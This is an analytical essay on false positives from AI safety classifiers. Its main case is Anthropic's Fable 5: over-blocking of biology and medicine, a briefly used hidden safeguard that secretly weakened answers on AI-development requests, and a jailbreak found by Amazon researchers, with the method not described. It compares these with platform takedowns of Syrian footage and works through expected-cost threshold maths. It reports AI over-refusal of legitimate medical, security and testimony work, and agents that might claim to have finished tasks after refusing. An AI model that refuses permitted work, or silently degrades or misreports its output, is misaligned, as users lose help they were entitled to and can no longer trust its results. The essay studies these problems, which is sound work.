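Anecdotes and benchmark notes cannot show how often a particular kind of question gets blocked, but the anonymous tester whose 120 exam questions included the giraffe problem at least counted the blocks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* breaks the 43 blocks down by subject.

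| Subject | Questions blocked (of 15) |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The tester ran each question in a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked only for the letter of the right answer. A program recorded whether each session returned an answer or an error message, so no one had to judge what counted as a refusal. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions.

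The tester's main finding was that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, the subject it was presumably meant to guard. The evidence for this is weak, because the classifier let through only four of the 30 questions in the two subjects, all of them in virology. If it had been equally likely to block questions in either subject, all four would have been in the same subject about one time in ten. The probe is much stronger evidence that the classifier made no allowance for how elementary a question was. The classifier blocked none of the computer security questions, which fits the policy Anthropic published in July, under which teaching is a benign use.

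The figures also come from one program at one point in time, and the tester used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection. Claude Code returned an error where Anthropic's chat apps would have switched to Opus 4.8, which could answer all of these questions, so a student using the app would still have got help with the giraffe question.

### The safeguard that users could not see

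Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave users no notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that it was described in a paragraph of the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. When the safeguard detected a request related to developing cutting-edge AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, it weakened Fable 5's answer. The user still received a reply and had no way to know that the model could have done better. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

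The company worried about speeding up AI development overall, though it admitted it was unsure how serious that risk was. Researchers objected within hours of the launch, mostly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought that what he called "secret sabotage" strengthened the charge that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

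Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can be aimed more narrowly and so produces very few false positives.

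Someone who sees a block can reword the request until it gets through, while someone who doesn't know about the filter has no reason to. A visible filter therefore also has to catch the reworded versions, and a wider filter catches more harmless requests.

But each mistake does more harm when the safeguard is hidden. A researcher who wrongly receives a weakened answer may think it is the best the model can do, and abandon a good idea without complaining or trying another model. The Syrian groups whose channels YouTube closed in 2017 could at least see that the channels were gone. The anonymous tester's method would not have worked on a hidden safeguard, because it counted error messages.

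After the reversal, Anthropic visibly sent flagged requests about AI development to Opus 4.8, as it did with those about biology and hacking. Goldman quotes an Anthropic spokesperson warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop blocking requests about AI development altogether.

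Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, was milder about the visible filters. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described them as apparently "quite sensitive" and frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them. Because the filters were disclosed, even some of Anthropic's harshest critics were more willing to tolerate over-blocking.

### A bypass report and a government order

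On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. For 19 days nobody outside the company could use Fable 5 for anything, including mathematics and philosophy, where the tester had found no wrongful blocks.

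Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and concluded that the bypass had unlocked only tasks within the safety margin. It said these were routine defensive security tasks that several weaker models could also do.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique, but this led to more wrongful blocks in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* linked the added limits to concerns the government had raised.

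If Anthropic's description is accurate, programmers faced more wrongful blocks in exchange for protection against something barely dangerous. The company had a strong incentive to accept this, since the alternative may have been a longer suspension. European platforms have a similar incentive to remove anything an official might later object to. But Anthropic also had an interest in portraying the bypass as minor. It reported that government testers had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which doesn't explain why the government had considered the bypass serious enough to justify the order.

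Part of the difficulty was that companies and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak's level depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. One that adds nothing to those tools automatically gets the lowest level. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic describes it, would probably rank at or near the bottom. With an accepted scale, a developer could more easily argue for leaving the filter unchanged.

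### The August rewrite

In early August, the retrained classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about laboratory results, symptoms or biology coursework saw far fewer fallbacks, and health professionals got more help with clinical tasks. According to Anthropic, the new classifier needed a smaller safety margin because it was better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones.

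Requests in dual-use fields such as virology still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It gave the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every request to isolate a toxin would also have blocked that project.

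Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful material and dual-use research, but it published no miss rate or other figures. Without these figures, an outsider cannot tell how much of the 85% drop in fallbacks came from more accurate classification and how much from letting more through.

In August, Anthropic reported an 85% drop in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, it described the same figure as a drop in how often the filter fired on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The two drops would be about equal only if nearly all the original fallbacks had been harmless questions of that kind. This is plausible, given how widely the filter blocked, but Anthropic has not published the breakdown.

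A separate safeguard does have a published catch rate. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse immediately after it responds. On Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures do not measure how much the blocking classifiers miss, because the system assesses answers after the model has given them, and its catch rate measures agreement with another classifier, which can itself be wrong. But Zhang and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also report that since June the system had uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so misses remained a real concern despite the wide blocking.

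### Whether the wide block brought the release forward

Anthropic defended the launch mainly by comparing it with a delay. It said that waiting for a better biology filter would have held Fable 5 back by "weeks or months". Programmers and economists would have had to wait because of a problem unrelated to their work. Biology students would have had to wait too, so the wide block left them no worse off than a delay would have.

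*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, supports part of this argument. It describes the safeguards as overeager and not especially precise, but notes that nobody had to use Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 was still available on the same terms as before. In this respect, a Fable 5 user lost less than a Syrian archivist whose only copies were on YouTube.

Ordinary biology questions began to get through about two months after the launch. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back until then, people who wanted it for other work would have lost those two months of access, or about 40 days after subtracting the suspension. That extra access is a substantial benefit for a model with many uses, assuming Anthropic could not have had a narrower filter ready in June.

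Professional biologists have a stronger complaint, because they were still waiting after August. Anthropic wrote that AI's greatest opportunity to do good was in biology and medicine, yet specialists in those fields could use Fable 5 least. Mythos 5 was more useful to them, but at first only a few researchers were to get it with the biology filters lifted. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity". He was directly criticizing the limit on AI development, which he said would hold back people building AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

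Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could use its best model for AI research while restricting everyone else's use of it. He thought the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Giving the public earlier access to Fable 5 does not answer this objection. A company that isn't subject to its own filter has less reason to notice the problems it causes, and may gain from restrictions that slow its competitors.

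These critics disagree with Anthropic about what to compare a widely filtered model with, as well as about the length of a delay. Anthropic compares it with no model, while the critics compare it with a model that more people could use fully. Whether the critics' alternative would have been safe enough depends largely on how much a narrower filter would have missed, which Anthropic has not disclosed.

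### Later versions and the November pause

Fable 5.1, which followed in September, narrowed the cybersecurity filter. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Anthropic also described this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. According to the model's system card, the safeguards otherwise aimed to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as before. Requests for penetration testing still went to a weaker model, as did requests to scan compiled programs, whose source code the user may not have, for vulnerabilities.

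This change makes the June episode look more damaging in hindsight. Anthropic had tightened its filter after a bypass that it said exposed only routine defensive work. Two months after the model's return, the company decided the public should be able to do much more of that kind of work.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and again gave the filters as the reason it could offer the model to everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directed organisations doing security or biomedical work to the recently expanded verification programmes for access to Mythos 5.2. The help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers all three Fable versions, describes their filters as "intentionally broad". It tells users to expect high rates of fallback to a weaker model in cybersecurity, although the Fable models can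 help with routine tasks. A large fraction of dual-use biology requests also fall back, as does a narrow set of requests about AI development.

The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the filter again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. That may help if an awkward phrase triggered the filter, but not if the trigger was a necessary passage in a document the user wants to discuss.

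Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it was holding back newer models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had paused general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Amodei said the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models required.

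It is unclear from the passage Johnson quotes whether the classifiers missed too much, blocked too much or both. The reference to more capable models suggests that misses were the main concern, since a stronger model can do more damage when a filter fails. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block widely so that it could release the model in June, before the filters were precise. That approach works only if the filter reliably catches the most dangerous requests, however many harmless ones it also blocks. By November Anthropic no longer thought its filters were good enough for the next models, and it accepted the kind of delay that Fable 5's wide blocking was meant to avoid.

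## What a wrongful block costs, and who pays

Part of the case for Fable 5's wide filters was that a wrongly blocked user loses little, because an older model can usually answer instead. Many Syrians who lost YouTube channels in 2017 had no comparable substitute. The harm from a wrongful block depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the loss, whether the person has a substitute, whether they know what happened, whether other people lose as well, and whether the mistakes keep falling on the same people.

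An invented example helps to compare deleted videos with refused AI requests. An investigator at a human rights group has 300 passages of Arabic testimony from former detainees and 2,000 posts by the armed group that held them. She asks an AI model to translate the testimony into English and to catalogue the posts by date, place and the commanders they show. Both tasks are routine in her field, but the testimony describes torture and the posts are terrorist propaganda.

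### Can anyone undo the loss?

A platform can restore a deleted video only if it still has the file, and often only if the uploader asks. Al Jaloud and colleagues point out that uploaders in war zones may be dead, under arrest or without email, which makes restoration nearly impossible. By their count, at least 206,077 videos of rights violations in Syria became unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019, including 381 that showed air strikes on hospitals or other medical facilities.

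A refused request doesn't destroy the testimony, and the investigator can ask again, though that may not work. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoir of Osman Agha, an Ottoman whom the Austrians captured in a 17th-century war and held for 11 years. The model left 208 of 755 sentences untranslated. On a second attempt it translated 34 of those, leaving 23% of the text untranslated. It also failed to translate 19% of a German version, so the memoir's content probably triggered the blocks, rather than the rarity of Ottoman Turkish. Google has since released several newer models, but few tests come closer to the investigator's task. Tekgürler chose a historical text partly to avoid experimenting on the testimony of living people.

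A refusal can still cause a permanent loss if it ends work before the work produces anything. There is then no result to restore, whereas a platform can put back a video it has kept. Weidener and colleagues note that AI systems for designing proteins chain several steps together, so one refusal stops all the later steps. If the investigator gives up on her catalogue and the platform deletes the posts before anyone saves them, a better model next year cannot recover the posts.

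### Does the person have a substitute?

A deleted video may be the only recording of an event, but someone whose request an AI model refuses can usually try another model, because models differ widely in how often they refuse. Across the 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested, refusal rates on the same biology prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Doctors had several substitutes for Fable 5 in July 2026, before Anthropic narrowed the model's biology filter. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest ten diagnoses for a rare-disease case, and 17% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused none of the rare-disease cases and at most 0.4% of the exam questions.

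However, the substitute may be less accurate. On a harder set of specialist exam questions, Fable 5 got 66% of the questions it answered right, compared with 55% for GPT-5 and 53% for Claude Opus 4.8. This comparison is rough because Fable 5 refused an eighth of the set, so the models did not answer quite the same questions.

The investigator has fewer options than a doctor with an exam question. The testimony she works with could identify witnesses, so her group may forbid her to send it to an outside company. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court handles confidential cases by running small models on its own computers, and clerks use these models to draft translations and summaries. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available models similar to the court's on 100 extracts from its public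 criminal rulings, selected for severity. GPT-OSS 20B refused 7% of translations and 15% of summaries, and Llama 3.3 70B refused 6% and 7%. The other three almost never refused.

An organisation that tries several models on its own material can therefore avoid most refusals and keep the material confidential. A small human rights group may not have the staff or the computers to do this.

### Does the person know?

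People usually find out when a platform removes their videos, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote in 2022 that platforms often don't tell them why. An investigator who might have used the video may never learn that it existed.

Users can normally tell when an AI model has refused a request, but the stated reason can be misleading. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that models asked to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues sometimes declined on the grounds that it was too long, yet GPT-4.1 repeated longer articles more than 380 times. A user who believed the explanation would waste time shortening the text.

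A model can also complete a task but add something the user did not ask for. In the Swiss test, Gemma 4 31B almost never refused, but it attached a warning or comment to 26.5% of its translations. The investigator would have to find and delete each one, because a witness statement should not contain remarks the witness never made.

Refusals are easiest to miss when a program sends the requests. If the investigator's software submits the 300 passages one at a time and the model refuses 7% of them, 21 come back without a translation. Software that joins the results without checking for refusals would produce a readable statement with 21 gaps, probably where the violence is worst. A lawyer who can't read Arabic might conclude that the witnesses never alleged the most serious crimes.

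*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about AI agents that defend computer networks. A person can rephrase a refused request, but after a refusal an agent might leave a system exposed and still report that it had finished the job. This is a prediction, because the study tested chat models in single exchanges, not agents.

### Do other people lose as well?

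When a platform deletes war footage, victims may lose evidence, and defendants may lose footage that would have cleared them. When an AI model refuses a request, the refusal can also harm people who never used the model, such as patients or the users of unpatched software. Researchers have measured how often models refuse such requests, but have much less evidence of how the refusals affect these people.

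Campbell and colleagues studied refusals in computer security using 2,390 real prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. They refused 44% of requests for help with system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them), 34% of requests for help analysing malware, and none of the requests for help reading system logs. A defender who gets no help with hardening may leave everyone who relies on the system less safe, but data from a student competition can't show how often this leads to a real breach.

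The medical evidence has the same gap, because no patient was waiting for the answers to Okonkwo and colleagues' questions. It does suggest which patients would have been affected. When they repeated the refused rare-disease cases in more neutral wording, Fable 5 still refused 91%. It refused nearly all the cases in a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, and about half of those in another. The cases it answered in the second collection were mostly autoimmune diseases that begin in adulthood. (The paper attributes these two rates to the original wording, but its figures for the separate collections add up to the total for the neutral wording.)

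A study of interviews with survivors of gun violence is closer to the investigator's work. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small Llama models to list the themes in excerpts from interviews with 21 Black men who had been treated for violent injuries in the Washington area. On average the models refused 44% of the requests, most often because they classed the descriptions of violence as too graphic. For some of the men, the models left up to 65% of what they had said unanalysed.

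The survivors had agreed to tell their stories, but they were not the ones using the model, so they could not rephrase anything it refused. Zhu and colleagues call the result "narrative erasure". The refusals did not noticeably reduce the share of the human researchers' themes that the models found, apparently because the same themes came up elsewhere in the interviews. Refusals could do more harm in a criminal investigation, where a single passage may be the only account of a particular killing.

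There is much less evidence for journalism and for research on extremism. The closest measurements are of a related task, rewriting hate speech to remove the abuse. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models wrongly refused to do this far more often in Spanish than in Chinese. Like cataloguing propaganda, the task requires a model to process offensive text for a legitimate purpose. But neither this result nor the tests on court rulings show how often a model would refuse to sort the investigator's 2,000 posts.

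### Do the mistakes keep falling on the same people?

Wrongful blocks on social media fall more heavily on some people than others, which probably makes them harder to work around than if everyone suffered a few. FRA's interviewees widely agreed that platforms are more likely to remove legitimate posts about certain topics, or by people who live in certain regions or speak certain languages. They considered Arabic particularly vulnerable because its many dialects may use the same word differently. Platforms also rely on official lists of terrorist organisations, which consist mostly of jihadist groups. A refugee from Syria or Afghanistan who writes about home is therefore more likely to mention a listed group, and to lose a post, than someone writing about the far right in Europe.

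The best-documented case is Meta's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. On the advice of its Oversight Board, Meta commissioned an independent review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which published its findings in 2022. According to FRA's summary, Meta removed too much Arabic content and relatively little Hebrew content that broke its rules. Its classifiers appeared to make more mistakes in Palestinian Arabic, and flagged posts may not have gone to reviewers who knew the dialect. Meta also mistakenly blocklisted the hashtag #AlAqsa because it resembled the name of an armed group, the Al-Aqsa Brigade. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results.

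Kurdish activists have complained of a similar pattern. According to Al Jaloud and colleagues, the Kurdistan Workers' Party is the only group seeking an independent Kurdistan that is on government terrorist lists, but posts by supporters of independence more broadly have repeatedly disappeared from Facebook.

People who expect their posts to be removed may stop writing them. FRA heard of migrants who avoided certain subjects, altered their spelling to get past filters or withdrew from activism because they feared being taken for terrorist sympathisers. The agency's interviewees accepted that this effect is hard to measure.

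AI models also treat languages unequally. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) gave three small open models the same prompts in 23 languages. The table compares ten languages common online, such as English and Japanese, with six rare online, such as Swahili and Khmer.

| Model | Harmless refused, common languages | Harmless refused, rare languages | Harmful refused, common languages | Harmful refused, rare languages |
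|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 13.5% | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 10.1% | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 5.9% | 83.5% | 32.5% |

Speakers of the rarer languages got more wrongful refusals and less protection from harmful answers. Stricter settings could not explain this, because they would have increased refusals of harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. Yoruba accounts for part of the gap. Without it, the average rate of wrongful refusals in the rarer languages falls from 9.9% to 6.5%. In Arabic, the three models refused between 1.0% and 2.8% of harmless prompts, only slightly more than in English. But these prompts were everyday instructions, and the investigator's requests are much more likely to be wrongly refused.

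More safety training can remove most of the difference between languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested a Llama model on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. The model refused 25% of them in Amharic and 5% in Dutch. After additional safety training in many languages, it refused none in Amharic and 0.5% in Dutch.

Models sometimes refuse English prompts more often than prompts in other languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refused prompts concerned race or ethnicity. *PowerBench* (2026) cites another study that found no clear difference between English and African languages. Which language is refused most also depends on the model. In Wuhrmann and colleagues' test, Llama refused 14% of translations into French and 2% of those into German.

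A user's dialect or profession can also make wrongful refusals more likely. In the interviews with gun-violence survivors, African American English and explicit words often led to refusals even when the speaker was not insulting anyone. Criminal lawyers and security staff regularly run into filters because their work is about crime and attacks, and explaining this to the model can lead to more refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments. When the prompt said that the user worked for a national supreme court, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 19% to 40%. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without the statement.

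The same pattern appeared in the security competition, where models refused 22% of the prompts in which students said they had permission and 12% of the others. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 14%, so the harder tasks in that group do not fully explain the difference. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such statements as a sign of misuse because attackers make them too.

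The effect is not universal. In the Swiss translation test, a one-sentence description of the court roughly halved the larger Llama model's refusals, so the investigator can't know in advance whether explaining her purpose will help. YouTube gave Syrian activists similar advice about explaining their purpose in 2017, but a human reviewer could read their explanations.

A single classifier can also make the same mistake for everyone who uses it. YouTube's classifier did this to Syrian channels in 2017, and an error in the shared hash database can spread a wrongful removal across several companies. Any doctor who gave Fable 5 a case of inherited metabolic disease in July 2026 would probably have got the same refusal. A correction also reaches everyone at once, as Anthropic's August retraining did for elementary biology. But people who had already abandoned their work, or decided the model was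 useless for it, may not have tried the model again.

### Do most people lose only minutes?

Defenders of wide filters can reply that most blocked users reword the question or open another chatbot, and lose a few minutes. The evidence supports this for ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them, or about two in 3,600. The highest refusal rate was GPT-4o's in Zulu, at 2%, or eight of 400 questions. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test of 610 mental health conversations, 18 of 20 models refused nothing. Fable 5 refused three conversations and Claude Opus 5 refused ten, though some of those ten were requests from clinicians about patient care.

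Fable 5 refused almost every rare-disease case, but even that would have done most doctors very little harm, because three other models in the same study answered.

The reply works less well for people who can't easily switch, such as court clerks who are allowed to use only the models on their own network. It also depends on some other model being willing to answer. If every major developer adopted similar filters, or a law required them to, a request refused by one model would usually be refused by the others. A few minutes' delay also matters more to someone defending a network during an attack than to a student revising for an exam.

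The harm to the investigator depends on whether she knows which 21 passages are missing. If she does, a human translator can do them in three and a half hours, at ten minutes each. If she doesn't, she loses no time, but the harm may be far greater, because prosecutors could decide whom to charge based on an incomplete statement. Her software could prevent this by listing every passage that has no translation.

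## Setting the threshold: wrongful blocks against missed harm

An operator who knows how much harm a wrongful block does still has to decide how many to accept for each harmful item caught. In February 2018, the British Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* announced a tool for finding Islamic State videos, with figures that seemed to make this decision easy. ASI Data Science had trained the tool on more than 1,000 of the group's videos. According to the announcement, it could detect 94% of the group's propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy" and would send only 50 of one million randomly selected videos to a human reviewer.

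### Fifty flags in a million

If all 50 of those videos were legitimate, the tool's false positive rate would be 0.005%. On a platform that receives 10 million videos a day, the tool would wrongly flag about 500 of them. The Home Office did not say how many of the videos would be propaganda, and without that base rate nobody can tell what share of the flags would be right. The table shows that share for several invented base rates.

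| Islamic State videos among 10 million | Caught | Legitimate videos flagged | Wrongful flags per catch | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 53 | 2% |
| 100 | 94 | 500 | 5 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 500 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 500 | 0.05 | 95% |

The accuracy figure adds almost no information, since a program that never flagged anything would score 99.999% if 100 of the 10 million videos were propaganda. Business Insider also mistook the figure for a detection rate in its headline, *The UK government has developed AI so powerful it can block 99.99%*. The tool would miss 6% of Islamic State videos, 600 times as many as the headline implied.

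Random uploads are also an easy test, because few of them look like propaganda. On the Shaam News Network's channel of nearly 400,000 videos, the tool would almost certainly have flagged many more than the 20 that a 0.005% rate implies, because so much of the footage showed fighting in Syria. According to Business Insider, ASI claimed that its tool could tell news from propaganda almost perfectly, but the Home Office published no error rate for news footage.

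For a platform with reviewers, 500 wrongful flags a day would be a small problem, because checking them at three minutes each would take 25 hours of staff time. But the Home Office also wanted smaller platforms to build the tool into their upload process, so that most propaganda would never appear online. If a platform without reviewers blocked everything the tool flagged, it would wrongly block 500 videos a day. The right threshold therefore depends on what happens to flagged videos as well as on the error rate.

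### The expected-cost rule

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) explains how to set a threshold when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In one example, a bank must decide whether to refuse a card payment. Given Elkan's figures for the bank's gains and losses, it should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $10,000 payment if the chance is above about 2%. The bank would therefore be right to refuse many large payments that are probably legitimate.

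The same reasoning applies to a safety classifier. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the classifier can detect about it. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrongful block and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the operator blocks the request, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because there is a 1 − p chance that the request was legitimate. If the operator allows it, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

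(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a wrongful block. If a miss is exactly as bad as a wrongful block, the operator should block requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. If it is about 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01%, so the operator should block even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless.

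The rule requires a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Elkan notes that some classifiers rank cases in roughly the right order but give scores much too close to 0 or 1. An operator using such a classifier has to run tests to find which score corresponds to the probability it wants.

A difference in base rates causes a larger distortion. Engineers often train a classifier on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but in real traffic perhaps one request in 100,000 is harmful. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another. If this classifier gives a real request a score of 99%, the formula puts the probability that the request is harmful at about 0.1%.

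An equivalent form of the rule separates the evidence from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. If π is the base rate, the operator should block when

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π.

If one in 100,000 requests is harmful and missing one does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, blocking is justified only when the evidence is more than about ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. A virus's name alone might not meet that standard, but the name together with a request to make the virus spread more easily probably would. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, the evidence would have to be more than about 100 times as common.

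### Ten million requests a day

Suppose an AI provider receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier catches 95 of those. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it also blocks about 50,000 legitimate requests, or 526 for every harmful one it catches. A classifier with the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests, or 53 for every harmful one.

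Now suppose the provider lowers the better classifier's threshold, raising recall to 97% and the false positive rate to 0.5%. The classifier catches only two more harmful requests and wrongly blocks 45,000 more legitimate ones, or 22,500 for each extra catch. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the provider should have left the threshold where it was, even though the average across all catches is only 515 wrongful blocks per catch.

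| Setting | Misses | Wrongful blocks | Total cost, counting a wrongful block as 1 and a miss as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Higher threshold | 5 | 5,000 | 55,000 |
| Lower threshold | 3 | 50,000 | 80,000 |

The lower threshold is the wrong choice if the higher one is available, even though a company could honestly defend it as much better than releasing the model with no filter. The expected-cost rule avoids this mistake because it applies to the marginal request, the one the operator would only just block, and not to the average of everything blocked.

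To justify its extra wrongful blocks, a stricter threshold also has to catch more harmful prompts, and whether a test shows this depends on which harmful prompts it includes. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tried one filter at many thresholds. The system answered few harmful prompts from a set called AdvBench across a wide range of thresholds, because the filter gave nearly all of them very high scores, but it answered many more of the harmful prompts from XSTest as the threshold rose. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would wrongly conclude that raising the threshold could greatly reduce blocking at almost no risk.

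There is little reason to assume that a model that blocks more than another is safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they answered harmful ones. Airavata refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still answered 12% of the harmful ones, while Llama 3 8B refused only 11% of the harmless prompts and answered 0.3% of the harmful ones. Earlier comparisons, including the one in OR-Bench, found that stricter models refused more harmless requests. The results can differ because models vary both in how cautious they are and in how well they separate harmful from harmless requests.

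### Counting only the harm a block prevents

A block is worth less if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Elkan's full formula can include this, because it also allows for costs that remain after a correct decision. Let R be the harm that still happens after the operator blocks a harmful request. The threshold becomes

C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − R).

Suppose a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, but the attacker could get 90% of the same help from a textbook. Blocking the attacker then prevents only 1,000 times the harm of a wrongful block, so the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the textbook offers all of the help, blocking prevents no harm, and the operator should allow the request however suspicious it looks.

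*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same subtraction for a whole AI product, estimating the harm that would occur with the product on the market and subtracting the harm that would occur without it. Developers' policies often use a similar standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy that counts only "material uplift" beyond publicly available research and tools, and criticises it for not specifying how much help is material.

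The right threshold also changes as existing tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let an AI model find the flaw before anyone else would have been severe. The same jailbreak would now score zero on Anthropic's scale for added capability, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic therefore wants Fable 5 to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find.

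This way of counting can fail when several companies use it at once. If three developers have equally capable models, each can point out that an attacker could use the other two, and all three may decide not to block. Each is right that its own filter alone would not stop the attacker, but together they could have prevented the harm. A developer should therefore be more reluctant to discount the harm when its competitors are likely to follow its lead.

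For biological weapons, how much harm a block prevents depends greatly on the request. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the help models give with information as already substantial, but their help with the whole process of making a weapon as low and uncertain. Blocking textbook facts about ricin prevents very little harm, while blocking advice about why an experiment with a dangerous virus keeps failing might prevent much more, since that advice is harder to find.

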